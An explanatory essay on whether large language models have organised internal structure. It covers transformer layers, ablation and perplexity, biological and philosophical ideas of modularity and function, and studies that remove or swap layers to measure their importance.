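# Do large language models have organised internal structure, and can differences between layers show it?

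## The question and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly making this prediction and adding one piece. Most large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for these models. A transformer is a stack of layers that are all built the same way. The layers contain numbers called parameters, which are random at first and are adjusted during training until the model predicts well.

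It is much less clear what training leaves inside the stack. The preprint *Sculpting Large Language Models* examines whether models have internal structure "akin to biological systems or engineered constructs", meaning parts comparable to an animal's organs or an engine's components. It uses ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what the model loses. It reports that layers and embedding dimensions (the individual numbers in the model's running record of each word) "are not equal", and that some strongly influence behaviour while others are redundant. The abstract names no models and gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how large these differences are. Differences between parts also don't establish that a model is organised, since the stones in a heap differ too.

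Other researchers have approached the same question through the study of the brain. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, ask whether very different optimisation processes lead to similar internal organisation, and compare language models with networks in the cerebral cortex. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) starts from aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury or disease. Neurologists have long mapped the brain by observing which abilities fail when a particular area is damaged, and the paper applies the same reasoning to models.

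### Organised parts or diffuse function

On one view, different parts of a trained model do different jobs. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier research that computational roles are "differentiated rather than homogeneous". This is plausible because matching a verb to a distant subject and recalling the capital of a country call for different computations, and something in the network has to carry out each one.

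The opposite view is that function is spread over all the parameters and no part is specialised. *Language Impairment as a Lens* describes models largely this way before testing the idea. In its description, models encode many kinds of linguistic structure in one shared space, and this distributed arrangement gives them "significant global redundancy". This view is also plausible, because training adjusts all the parameters together to improve predictions, and nothing in the procedure rewards placing each function in its own part of the model.

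If the parts of a model have roles, removing one should harm some abilities and spare others, whereas if function is diffuse, the harm should depend mainly on the amount removed and hardly at all on its location. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* allows, however, that redundancy may coexist with specialised structure, so a model could have a few parts with definite roles and much redundancy among the rest.

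Researchers also disagree about whether parts are the right thing to look for. The forum post *Interpretability through two lenses* contrasts two approaches. The mainstream approach is to break a model into small components, as a biologist maps cellular pathways. The other is to look for simple laws that describe the whole model, as a physicist does with a gas. The pressure of a gas obeys a simple law, although no single molecule has a pressure. A model could likewise be orderly as a whole without having specialised parts.

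### Why the design does not settle it

People designed the architecture of language models, but it contains very little that helps answer whether the models have organised internal structure. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It specified "a stack of N = 6 identical layers" for the half that takes in the source sentence and a similar stack of six for the half that produces the translation. The layers in each stack perform the same operations at the same sizes but use different parameters. Bogdan (2025) observes in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* that repeating layers of one size is still the usual practice. The two models in that study have 28 and 80 layers.

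The specification therefore fixes how a layer multiplies and adds, but it does not assign grammar to layer 2 or arithmetic to layer 5. Before training, two layers differ only in their random numbers and in their position, which determines what input each one receives. Any difference in role has to develop during training, and the training procedure does not assign roles either. Each step takes a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times.

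Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens work on language models to gardening more than to engineering. In the article, Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, draws the comparison with a tomato plant whose gardener has watered and weeded it but still cannot explain how it works.

### One token through a small model

The teaching slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) use the unfinished sentence "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" as an example. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each year here splits into two tokens, so the last token is "17", and the model has to predict the two digits that follow. Suppose the model has the same sizes as Vaswani and colleagues' base version: six layers, 512 dimensions, eight attention heads per layer and 2,048 neurons in each MLP. Today's version of the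 design keeps only one stack of layers, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

**Embedding.** A table holds a list of 512 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the list for the token "17" and adds information about the token's position in the sentence. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and every layer reads and adds to. A dimension is one entry in this list, so dimension 40 is the fortieth number. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls the stream a "shared communication channel" among the components. This description of a transformer goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and is mathematically equivalent to the older description of stacked blocks.

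**Attention.** The first part of each layer moves information between tokens. It consists of eight attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a list of 64 numbers, from the stream of the last token, and a key and a value of the same length from the stream of every token up to that point. To score each token, the head multiplies the query and the token's key number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With only two tokens, scores of 2 and 0 would become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and converts the sum back into a list of 512 numbers. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "32" and so bring the starting year into the last token's stream, where the model can use it.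 The attention output is the sum of the outputs of all eight heads.

The second part of the layer, the **multilayer perceptron (MLP)** or feed-forward network, works on each token separately. It computes 2,048 weighted sums of the 512 numbers in the stream and passes each sum through a non-linear function. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, this function changes negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for these 2,048 values. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed list of 512 numbers, scaled by its response, to the MLP output.

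The layer adds both outputs to what was already there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update in this form:

h_next = h + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the residual stream of one token as it enters the layer, and h_next is the stream as it leaves. The order of the two parts matters because the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it. Modern models also rescale each part's input, which keeps training stable.

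The six layers of this small model are the same size. Each has about 3.1 million parameters, a third of them in attention and the rest in the MLP.

**Read-out.** After the sixth layer, a final matrix converts the last token's 512 numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the example from the slides, the token "35" gets a probability of 0.40.

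Every component adds its output to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues therefore write the final stream as the sum of the starting embedding, the output of every head and the output of every MLP. For the small model, that makes 1 + 48 + 6 = 55 terms. If a layer is removed, the stream passes that point unchanged and the later layers can still run. However, the final sum loses that layer's own contribution, and all the later layers read a stream that lacks it.

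### Removing parts and measuring the loss

Ablation means removing a part, or replacing its output, and measuring how much performance falls. *Intro to Interpretability* shows the simplest version on the sentence about the war. Multiplying one component's output by zero lowers the probability of "35" from 0.40 to 0.15, so the component mattered for this prediction.

Besides zero, Ferrando and colleagues list several other replacements for a component's output: its average over many texts, its value on one different text, or its value on an input with random noise added. The choice can change the result. Suppose a component adds nearly the same list of numbers whatever the text. Zeroing its output removes a constant that the later layers adjusted to during training, so the damage may be large. Replacing its output with the average changes almost nothing. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros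 and noise can push a model into internal states that never occur in normal use, and the measured damage is then weak evidence of what the component ordinarily does.

A single prediction is also a narrow basis for judging a part. Researchers usually measure performance over a longer text, and the common yardstick is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts; lower is better. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text of N words:

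perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/N)

The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* interpret perplexity as a branching factor, roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each step. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that guessed uniformly at random among V words would have a perplexity of V.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the intact model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If ablating layer 1 lowers the probabilities to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the product is 1/512 and the perplexity is 8. The importance of layer 1, measured as the rise in perplexity, is therefore 4. Ablating each layer in turn gives an importance profile, which lists the loss in performance from each ablation in layer order. The figures below are invented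 and show only the form of a profile.

| Layer ablated | Perplexity | Rise over the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Layer 3 in this table is redundant, since removing it has very little effect. The table doesn't show whether other layers do the same work or this text didn't need that work at all. The entries also can't be added together to predict the effect of removing several layers. If layers 3 and 5 can each stand in for the other, removing both could have an effect far larger than 0.5, and a profile made by removing one layer at a time would not show this.

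Researchers can make a profile of dimensions the same way, by setting one coordinate of the stream to zero throughout the model. For the small model, that profile would have 512 entries.

### Three levels at which structure could exist

The parts discussed so far are layers, components of layers and dimensions, because the model's design defines these. The structure of a trained model may not follow those boundaries. It could exist on at least three levels.

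The coarsest level is the layer. The small model has six, and each could have its own role or share one with its neighbours.

Single units are smaller than a layer. They are the 512 dimensions of the residual stream and the 2,048 neurons of each MLP. (The 48 attention heads lie between a layer and a unit in size.) Ferrando and colleagues use a rotation to explain an important difference between dimensions and neurons. If a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, we can rotate the intermediate numbers, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix. The output stays the same, so the individual coordinates had no special standing. In an MLP, a non-linear function is applied to each neuron separately, so a rotation would generally change the output, and a neuron is more likely to mean something by itself.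 The residual stream has no such function acting on it directly, so theory suggests that its coordinates should be arbitrary, according to Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Measurements are needed to show whether trained models conform to the theory.

The third level consists of directions and groups. A direction is a fixed mixture of dimensions. For example, a model whose stream has only two dimensions might use the sum of the two numbers to record whether a word is plural. If the stream is (3, 1), the sum is 4. Zeroing the first dimension gives (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so part of the record survives, and anything else the first dimension helped to encode has changed too. It is more precise to subtract the part of the list that lies along the direction, here (2, 2). This leaves (1, −1), whose sum is zero, and the difference between the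 two numbers is still 2. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that models encode features, meaning properties of the input that a person could name, in such directions or in small sets of them. A group may be a circuit, which is a set of units and connections, possibly scattered over many layers, that together carry out one computation.

An answer at one level doesn't settle the question at the others. A highly organised model could have six equally important layers if each layer contained a small piece of every circuit. One layer could also matter far more than the rest and still have no distinct parts inside it. Similarly, all 512 dimensions could be equally important in a model with sharply defined directions, if each direction were spread thinly over all the dimensions. *Sculpting Large Language Models* makes a claim about layers and dimensions, which could be correct whether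 or not any direction or circuit in the model has a role of its own.

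## What organisation means in organisms and machines

Biologists can check how a kidney differs from a stone in a heap. The kidney's cells interact with one another far more than with the cells of the lung. It removes waste from the blood, and animals have kidneys today because earlier kidneys did that job. Machine parts have similar properties, but a designer takes the place of evolution. Each property suggests a separate test for the layers, dimensions and circuits of a language model, and a model could pass one and fail another.

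### Strong links inside a part, weak links outside it

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave an account of parts that applies to firms and molecules as well as organisms. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones.

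The table below describes such a building, with two rooms, A and B, of two cubicles each. The numbers are invented, and each is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B at 14 and 8. Room A's cubicles soon settle near their average of 25, and room B's near 11. All four reach 18 only much later. If the cubicles are the same size, differences inside a room shrink about a hundred times as fast as the difference between the rooms.

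Simon says that in such systems, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. For example, room B warms according to the average temperature of room A, regardless of which of A's cubicles was warmer at the start. Simon adds that very few conceivable systems behave this way, although many natural ones do.

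To test a language model for near-decomposability, a researcher needs a similar table for its layers. Ablation can supply one. A simple measure compares the damage from removing two layers together with the damage from removing each alone:

interaction of layers i and j = rise(i and j) − rise(i) − rise(j)

In the invented profile for the six-layer model, removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 0.1, and removing layer 5 alone raised it by 0.4. If removing both raised it by 3.0, their interaction would be 3.0 − (0.1 + 0.4) = 2.5. Six layers make 15 such pairs, and the model would be nearly decomposable if the layers fell into groups with large interactions within each group and interactions close to zero between groups.

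The groups need not consist of neighbouring layers. Simon remarks that we usually find the parts of a cell by looking, as we would find raisins in a cake, but that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. The residual stream also allows this between distant layers of a transformer. It connects all the layers, but that need not rule out separate blocks. Simon loosened his definition to allow for one common subsystem of this kind, using an example from economics in which most industries trade mainly with a few others, while consumption has strong ties to nearly all of them.

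*Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity is a harder problem for this approach. In the building, doubling a temperature difference doubles the flow of heat, so a weak link stays weak. But an MLP neuron may output zero until its input passes a threshold, then respond strongly. A link between two layers could therefore look negligible on most texts but matter a great deal on a few.

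### Duplicates and substitutes

A part can do a definite job and still score low in an importance profile, because something else can do the job in its absence. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates this with a boat that has twin engines, which are duplicates, and a boat that has sails and oars, which are quite different but can both move it. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) use the term degeneracy for the second case, where elements with different structures perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, several different codons stand for the same amino acid.

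Duplicates and degenerate parts can both look redundant under ablation, but they behave differently when the task changes. If a boat has two identical engines, losing one matters little in any weather, as long as the other runs. If it has a sail and oars, losing the oars matters little on a windy day but a great deal on a calm one. *Degeneracy* describes degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent.

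Two layers of a language model might both be able to supply a common fact, while only one of them could also complete a rhyme. A researcher who tested the model only on factual sentences would find the layers redundant, but tests on verse would show that they are not interchangeable. A system can therefore be organised even when its parts overlap. *Degeneracy* cites simulations by Tononi and colleagues in which a measure of complexity rose with degeneracy. The measure was low both when neurons fired independently and when they all fired nearly in unison.

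Whole systems can be degenerate too. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder on a small circuit that produces a rhythm. Two simulated versions of the circuit produced the same activity with entirely different ion channels and synapses, and recordings from animals also showed the same rhythm despite structural differences. Two equally skilled language models could likewise have different internal arrangements, so a part found in one model could be real even if a researcher found no counterpart in the other.

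### What a part is for

Every part of an organism or machine has many effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping seems to be its function. Philosophers have two main accounts of what distinguishes a part's function from its other effects.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines function by causal role, meaning what a part contributes to something the whole system can do. On an assembly line, a worker's function is the task we cite when we explain how the line makes its product. In slightly simplified form, his definition has two conditions. The function of x in a system is to do F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if:

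- x is capable of doing F in the system; and
- the analysis adequately explains the capacity to do G, in part by appeal to x's capacity to do F.

Pumping is thus the heart's function in an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen.

The definition could be too broad, because the heartbeat also helps to explain the throbbing noise of the circulation. Cummins answers that some analyses are more informative than others. An analysis is more informative if the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity it explains and different in kind from it, and if much of the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by describing components that only store ones and zeros meets these criteria well, while explaining the body's noise by the noises of its organs meets them all poorly. Cummins accepts that the distinction is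 one of degree.

Much ablation work on language models is close to the example of the noise. If removing a layer makes predictions worse, we learn that the layer contributes to prediction, which is the capacity we wanted to explain. For the sentence about the war, a better analysis might be that one head copies the starting year and a later MLP favours larger numbers, since neither step is itself the ability to finish the sentence.

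Cummins also shows why a part can have a function without being necessary. The function of the left kidney is to remove waste, although a person with a healthy right kidney can live without it. Likewise, a layer may have a function even if removing it does not worsen the model's performance.

The other main account defines function by history. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds, roughly, that a thing has F as its proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists because they did F. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the genes for hearts to spread. The noise hearts make played no part in this. Philosophers call this kind of function a selected effect. Larry Wright had earlier argued that a thing's function explains why it is there, an assumption Cummins rejects. Karen Neander, whose defence of the historical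 account Millikan praises, presented it as an analysis of the concept of function.

Millikan's main argument is that Cummins's definition of function seems unable to account for malfunction, because it requires a part to be capable of performing its function. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it diseased. *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* rejects this objection and argues that causal-role accounts can explain dysfunction too. Millikan also observes that clouds have a causal role in the water cycle, producing rain, but no purpose.

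The historical account also has an odd consequence. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person that forms by chance from scattered molecules. The double's heart would pump, but it would have no proper function because it has the wrong history. On Cummins's account, it would have the same function as any other heart. *Rethinking Biological Functions* raises a more ordinary difficulty. A new trait that helps bacteria survive seems to have a function at once, before it has undergone generations of selection.

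*Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis explains what a system can do, but argues that he went too far in dismissing history. The two accounts require different evidence. Researchers can establish a part's causal role by experimenting on the finished model, but to establish a selected effect they also need to know how the part formed during training.

### Whether training selects functions

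Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. For a parameter θ, the simplest rule is:

θ_new = θ − η × slope

The slope is the rate at which the loss, a measure of prediction error, rises as θ rises, and η is a small step size. With θ = 0.50, a slope of 2 and η = 0.01, the new value of θ is 0.48, and the loss falls by about 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

A trained model's parameters have their present values largely because changes toward those values lowered the loss, which gives a simple case for saying that trained parts have selected functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of such theories usually allow the selection to be natural selection or some similar process. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, considers histories of learning as well as selection as a basis for functions in machine learning.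 *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) goes further and argues that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Fine-tuning on human preferences can do this explicitly, and in limited domains text prediction alone may be enough.

Others doubt that the history is of the right kind. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. On its account, the internal states of a model trained only on text represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that a model's connection with the world derives from the people who rate its answers.

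These objections mostly concern what a model's states are about, so they don't rule out a more modest function, such as keeping track of the contexts in which a word appears. Mallory gives almost this account of word embeddings in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*.

Another difficulty is that gradient descent works differently from natural selection. Natural selection acts on a population whose members leave different numbers of copies. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network by calculating which small changes would improve it, so different versions don't compete. A defender of the comparison can reply that each version of the network is a modified copy of the one before, and that the slope used to adjust each parameter depends on what that parameter was doing in a real prediction.

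The answer may also depend on the kind of part. Developers choose the number of layers, and ordinary training does not change it, so the history of training can explain what layer 3 contains but not why it exists. The case for a selected function is stronger for a circuit, because the network might not have contained it before training, when the weights were random, and it may have formed because it lowered the loss. It could also be a by-product of some other change, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping. To tell which, researchers would have to follow the circuit through training and find out whether it grew because of its effect on the loss.

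### Parts with a plan

Machines raise fewer of these doubts, because their designers decide in advance what each part is for. A car's fuel pump has a specification for how much fuel it must deliver and at what pressure, an interface through which it receives fuel and passes it on, and an intended role in the engine. A mechanic can replace it with another make that meets the same specification. Similarly, Cummins says that each symbol in an electronic diagram stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, and that the lines show how to connect the objects. With a plan like this, researchers can check whether a method finds the machine's actual parts, as they have done with a microprocessor.

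Cummins grants that a designer's intention can explain why a part is present. The upright piece of a sundial, for example, is there because somebody wanted it to cast a shadow. He then imagines a stone that fell by accident onto an ancient mosaic, where local people have used it for centuries to tell the time. That use does not explain how the stone got there.

The design of a transformer layer gives it fixed operations and an exact interface, as in a machine part, but not the intended role that a machine part also has. Because all the interfaces match, a researcher can swap two layers and still run the model, whether or not the layers do the same work.

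### Why modules evolve

Organisms have modules although nobody designed them. A network is modular in the sense used here if its units form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them.

Simon explains the advantage with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and combines them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus completes only about 44 watches in a million attempts and takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Complex systems should therefore evolve faster when they have stable intermediate forms. The argument applies poorly to a language model, which has all its layers from the start and does not fall apart when training stops.

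Other explanations depend on the pressures on a network. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved networks in simulations where the goal kept changing but successive goals shared subproblems. Modular networks emerged because a network with a separate part for each subproblem could adapt to a new goal just by recombining those parts. When the goal stayed the same, the evolved networks were not modular.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether penalising connections could produce modules without any change of goal. They evolved small networks that received patterns from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to report whether both the left and right halves contained an object. In one condition, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. The researchers ran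 50 trials of each condition for 25,000 generations.

The modularity measure Q compares the number of connections inside the best available groups with the number expected in random networks with the same total number of connections. For the last row of the table, Clune and colleagues took networks that had mastered the task and changed the question to whether an object appeared on either side.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
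|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt to the new question | 65 | 3 |

Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. A connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together, so modules in a network do not prove that its task has matching parts. Networks without a cost answered almost everything correctly with no separate modules for left and right, so doing well on a task with clear parts is poor evidence that a network is modular. Similarly, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that networks without a connection cost did not become hierarchical, with modules inside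 modules, even when the task was hierarchical.

Ordinary language-model training has no pressure quite like either of these. In the standard design, every MLP neuron connects to every dimension of the stream, and training adds no penalty for using more connections or for the distance they span. Many developers add weight decay, a small penalty that typically grows with the square of each parameter, not with the number of connections. One parameter of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two parameters of 0.5 that together have the same effect have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so weight decay can favour spreading a computation across more connections.

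Changing goals put only weak pressure on language models. Training text includes recipes, legal documents and computer programs, which share subproblems such as keeping track of names. But developers usually mix these texts together, and the goal of predicting the next token stays the same, so the model seldom has to be reorganised for a new goal. Later fine-tuning does change the goal, but only a few times.

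The simulations therefore give some reason, though not a strong one, to expect that training alone will not produce modules. The simulated networks were tiny and changed by random mutation, and Clune and colleagues think modularity probably has several causes.

### Five claims about structure

The statement that a language model has organised internal structure could mean at least five things. The list below is roughly in order of strength, although a model could satisfy a later claim and fail an earlier one.

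1. Parts differ in importance. Removing some layers or dimensions does more damage than removing others. If function were perfectly diffuse, all parts of the same size would matter equally. A more realistic diffuse view also predicts some unevenness, because layers start with different random numbers and occupy different positions.

2. The differences recur across training runs and models. On the diffuse view, differences that come from the random starting numbers should change from run to run. Differences that come from position could recur even if no layer had a role. Researchers therefore need a null model, meaning a network without the claimed structure, such as an untrained or shuffled one, to see which patterns appear anyway. Deng and Jin's comparison with the cerebral cortex extends the search for recurrence to brains.

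3. Parts are specialised. A specialised part matters for some tasks and not for others of similar difficulty. On the diffuse view, the location of the damage should hardly matter, and difficult tasks should suffer before easy ones.

4. Parts are separable. The parts form groups with strong interactions inside and weak ones outside, as in Simon's building, so a researcher can change one group without much disturbing the work of the others. On the diffuse view, no way of grouping the parts should do much better than a random grouping.

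5. The interactions of the parts explain behaviour. This requires an analysis of the kind Cummins describes, in which simple operations and their connections account for a complex ability. A correct analysis should also predict what the model will do on new inputs and after new kinds of damage. The diffuse view predicts that no short list of parts will be enough. An accurate account would have to include most of the parameters or, as with the pressure of a gas, describe the model as a whole.

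## How much each layer matters

Researchers use four main methods to test whether layers differ in importance and whether the differences recur across models. They bypass a layer, swap it with its neighbour, compare its output with its input, or remove several consecutive layers. The results agree on a broad pattern but also depend on the task the altered model has to perform.

### Bypassing one layer

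In symbols, layer ℓ updates the residual stream like this:

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the stream as it enters the layer, and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is everything the layer adds. To bypass the layer, a researcher replaces f_ℓ(x_ℓ) with zero.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that removing a layer gives the next layer a different input from the one it received in training, so the damage to the model's performance is a good measure of the removed layer's importance only if this mismatch is small. They also expect early layers to score higher simply because of their position, since a change near the start affects every later layer.

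The method comes from research on image recognition. Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that image networks with an additive stream keep working when layers are removed, whereas networks without one do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes what may be the first such experiment on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

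Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, found a second fragile point, the last layer. They removed single layers from Llama 2-7B, trained mainly on English, and Baichuan2-7B, which focuses on Chinese. Many middle and later layers made little difference, but the first layers and the last one mattered more. They then removed each half of Llama 2-7B's last layer separately and measured perplexity on 100 samples from a collection of books.

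| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the read-out. So a layer's high score can reflect just one of its two parts.

### Swapping two neighbours

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared removing a layer with swapping it and the next one. After a swap, layer ℓ+1 runs first and layer ℓ reads its result:

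y = x_ℓ + f_(ℓ+1)(x_ℓ)

x_(ℓ+2) = y + f_ℓ(y)

Suppose the stream is a single number, 10. Layer A adds 2, and layer B adds a tenth of its input. In the normal order, the stream becomes 12 and then 13.2. In the swapped order, it becomes 11 and then 13. Removing A would give 11, and removing B would give 12. The swap changes the result least because both layers still contribute, and only B's contribution changes, from 1.2 to 1.

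Swapping two layers may do no harm because their order doesn't matter, or because neither layer does much. Removing each layer on its own helps to distinguish these explanations. If removing either one does harm but swapping them does not, the layers do useful work in either order.

Lad and colleagues studied five families of models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main removal and swapping experiments used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with text from a corpus of one million tokens and no retraining. They recorded how often the damaged model's most probable next token was the same as the intact model's. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities:

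KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for each token i. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the damaged model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. The most probable token is the same in both models, so a count of matching predictions would show no damage.

The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions after one layer was removed or two were swapped. That range can't include interventions on the first layer, which were catastrophic in every model and spread the predictions over many tokens. The middle layers were robust to both interventions, and swapping two of them did less harm than removing one. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

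### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages, in order of depth:

- Detokenization: the earliest layers combine pieces of words, and words that belong together, into larger units. Attention heads in these layers put much of their weight on nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 links the last piece of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its first piece.
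- Feature engineering: the following layers work out what the text is about. A simple classifier that reads the stream can tell whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and it does so most accurately in the middle of the model.
- Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components together turn this information into a prediction. Lad and colleagues applied the final read-out matrix to the stream after each layer and saw the predictions begin to narrow here. MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens also become common, reaching a peak at about 85% of the model's depth.
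- Residual sharpening: in the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, which may remove unlikely candidates.

The removal experiments alone would also fit a simpler account, in which the layers at the two ends differ from the rest and the middle layers are all alike. The case for two stages in the middle depends on the classifier, the early read-outs and the neuron counts. These methods measure what an observer can extract from the stream or the parameters at each depth, which is weaker evidence about what the layers do than an intervention would be.

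Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls the account "a hypothesis". Even if the account is correct, all text goes through these stages, so they don't show that any layer is specialised for particular tasks.

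### Comparing a layer's input and output

Researchers can also score a layer without damaging the model. Men and colleagues introduced Block Influence (BI), which measures how far a layer turns the direction of the stream:

BI_ℓ = 1 − average of cos(x_ℓ, x_(ℓ+1))

The average is over many tokens and texts. The cosine of two lists of numbers a and b is their product, added up entry by entry, divided by the product of their lengths:

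cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a layer receives the stream (4, 3) and adds (−1, 1), giving an output of (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the layer's score is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A layer that changed nothing would score 0.

Using this score assumes that a layer matters in proportion to how far it turns the stream, which isn't always true. A layer that turned (4, 3) into (8, 6) would score 0 even though it had doubled every number, making later layers' additions count for less. A layer could also turn the stream only slightly and still supply the one detail that decides the next word.

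Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher BI scores generally raised perplexity more. They also ranked layers by depth alone and by the size of each layer's addition relative to its output. Removing the layers with the lowest BI scores preserved performance best, although ranking by relative size did almost as well.

An advantage of similarity scores is that researchers can score every layer at once by running ordinary text through the intact model. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) also prefers cosine similarity to perplexity because perplexity depends heavily on the test text, so different texts lead to the removal of different layers. But similarity scores depend on an arbitrary choice of measure. In the same study, deeper layers looked most similar when measured by dot product, and earlier layers did when measured by plain distance.

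### Removing many layers

In 2024, researchers were interested in removing layers mainly to make models smaller, which is called pruning. Men and colleagues scored all the layers of an intact model and deleted those with the lowest BI scores. This method assumes that a layer's score still shows how much the layer matters after others have been removed, which may not be true if two layers can each compensate for the loss of the other.

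Gromov and colleagues instead removed a run of consecutive layers and judged the run as a whole. They measured the angle between the stream entering the run and the stream n layers later:

d(x_ℓ, x_(ℓ+n)) = (1/π) × arccos(cos(x_ℓ, x_(ℓ+n)))

They computed this distance at the last token of each text, because only that token's stream can draw on the whole text. They chose n, found the starting layer with the smallest average distance, deleted the n layers from there and connected the layers on either side of the gap. An 80-layer model has only 41 runs of 40 consecutive layers, but about 10^23 possible sets of 40 layers. Considering only consecutive layers makes the search easy, but it would miss a set of removable layers scattered through the model.

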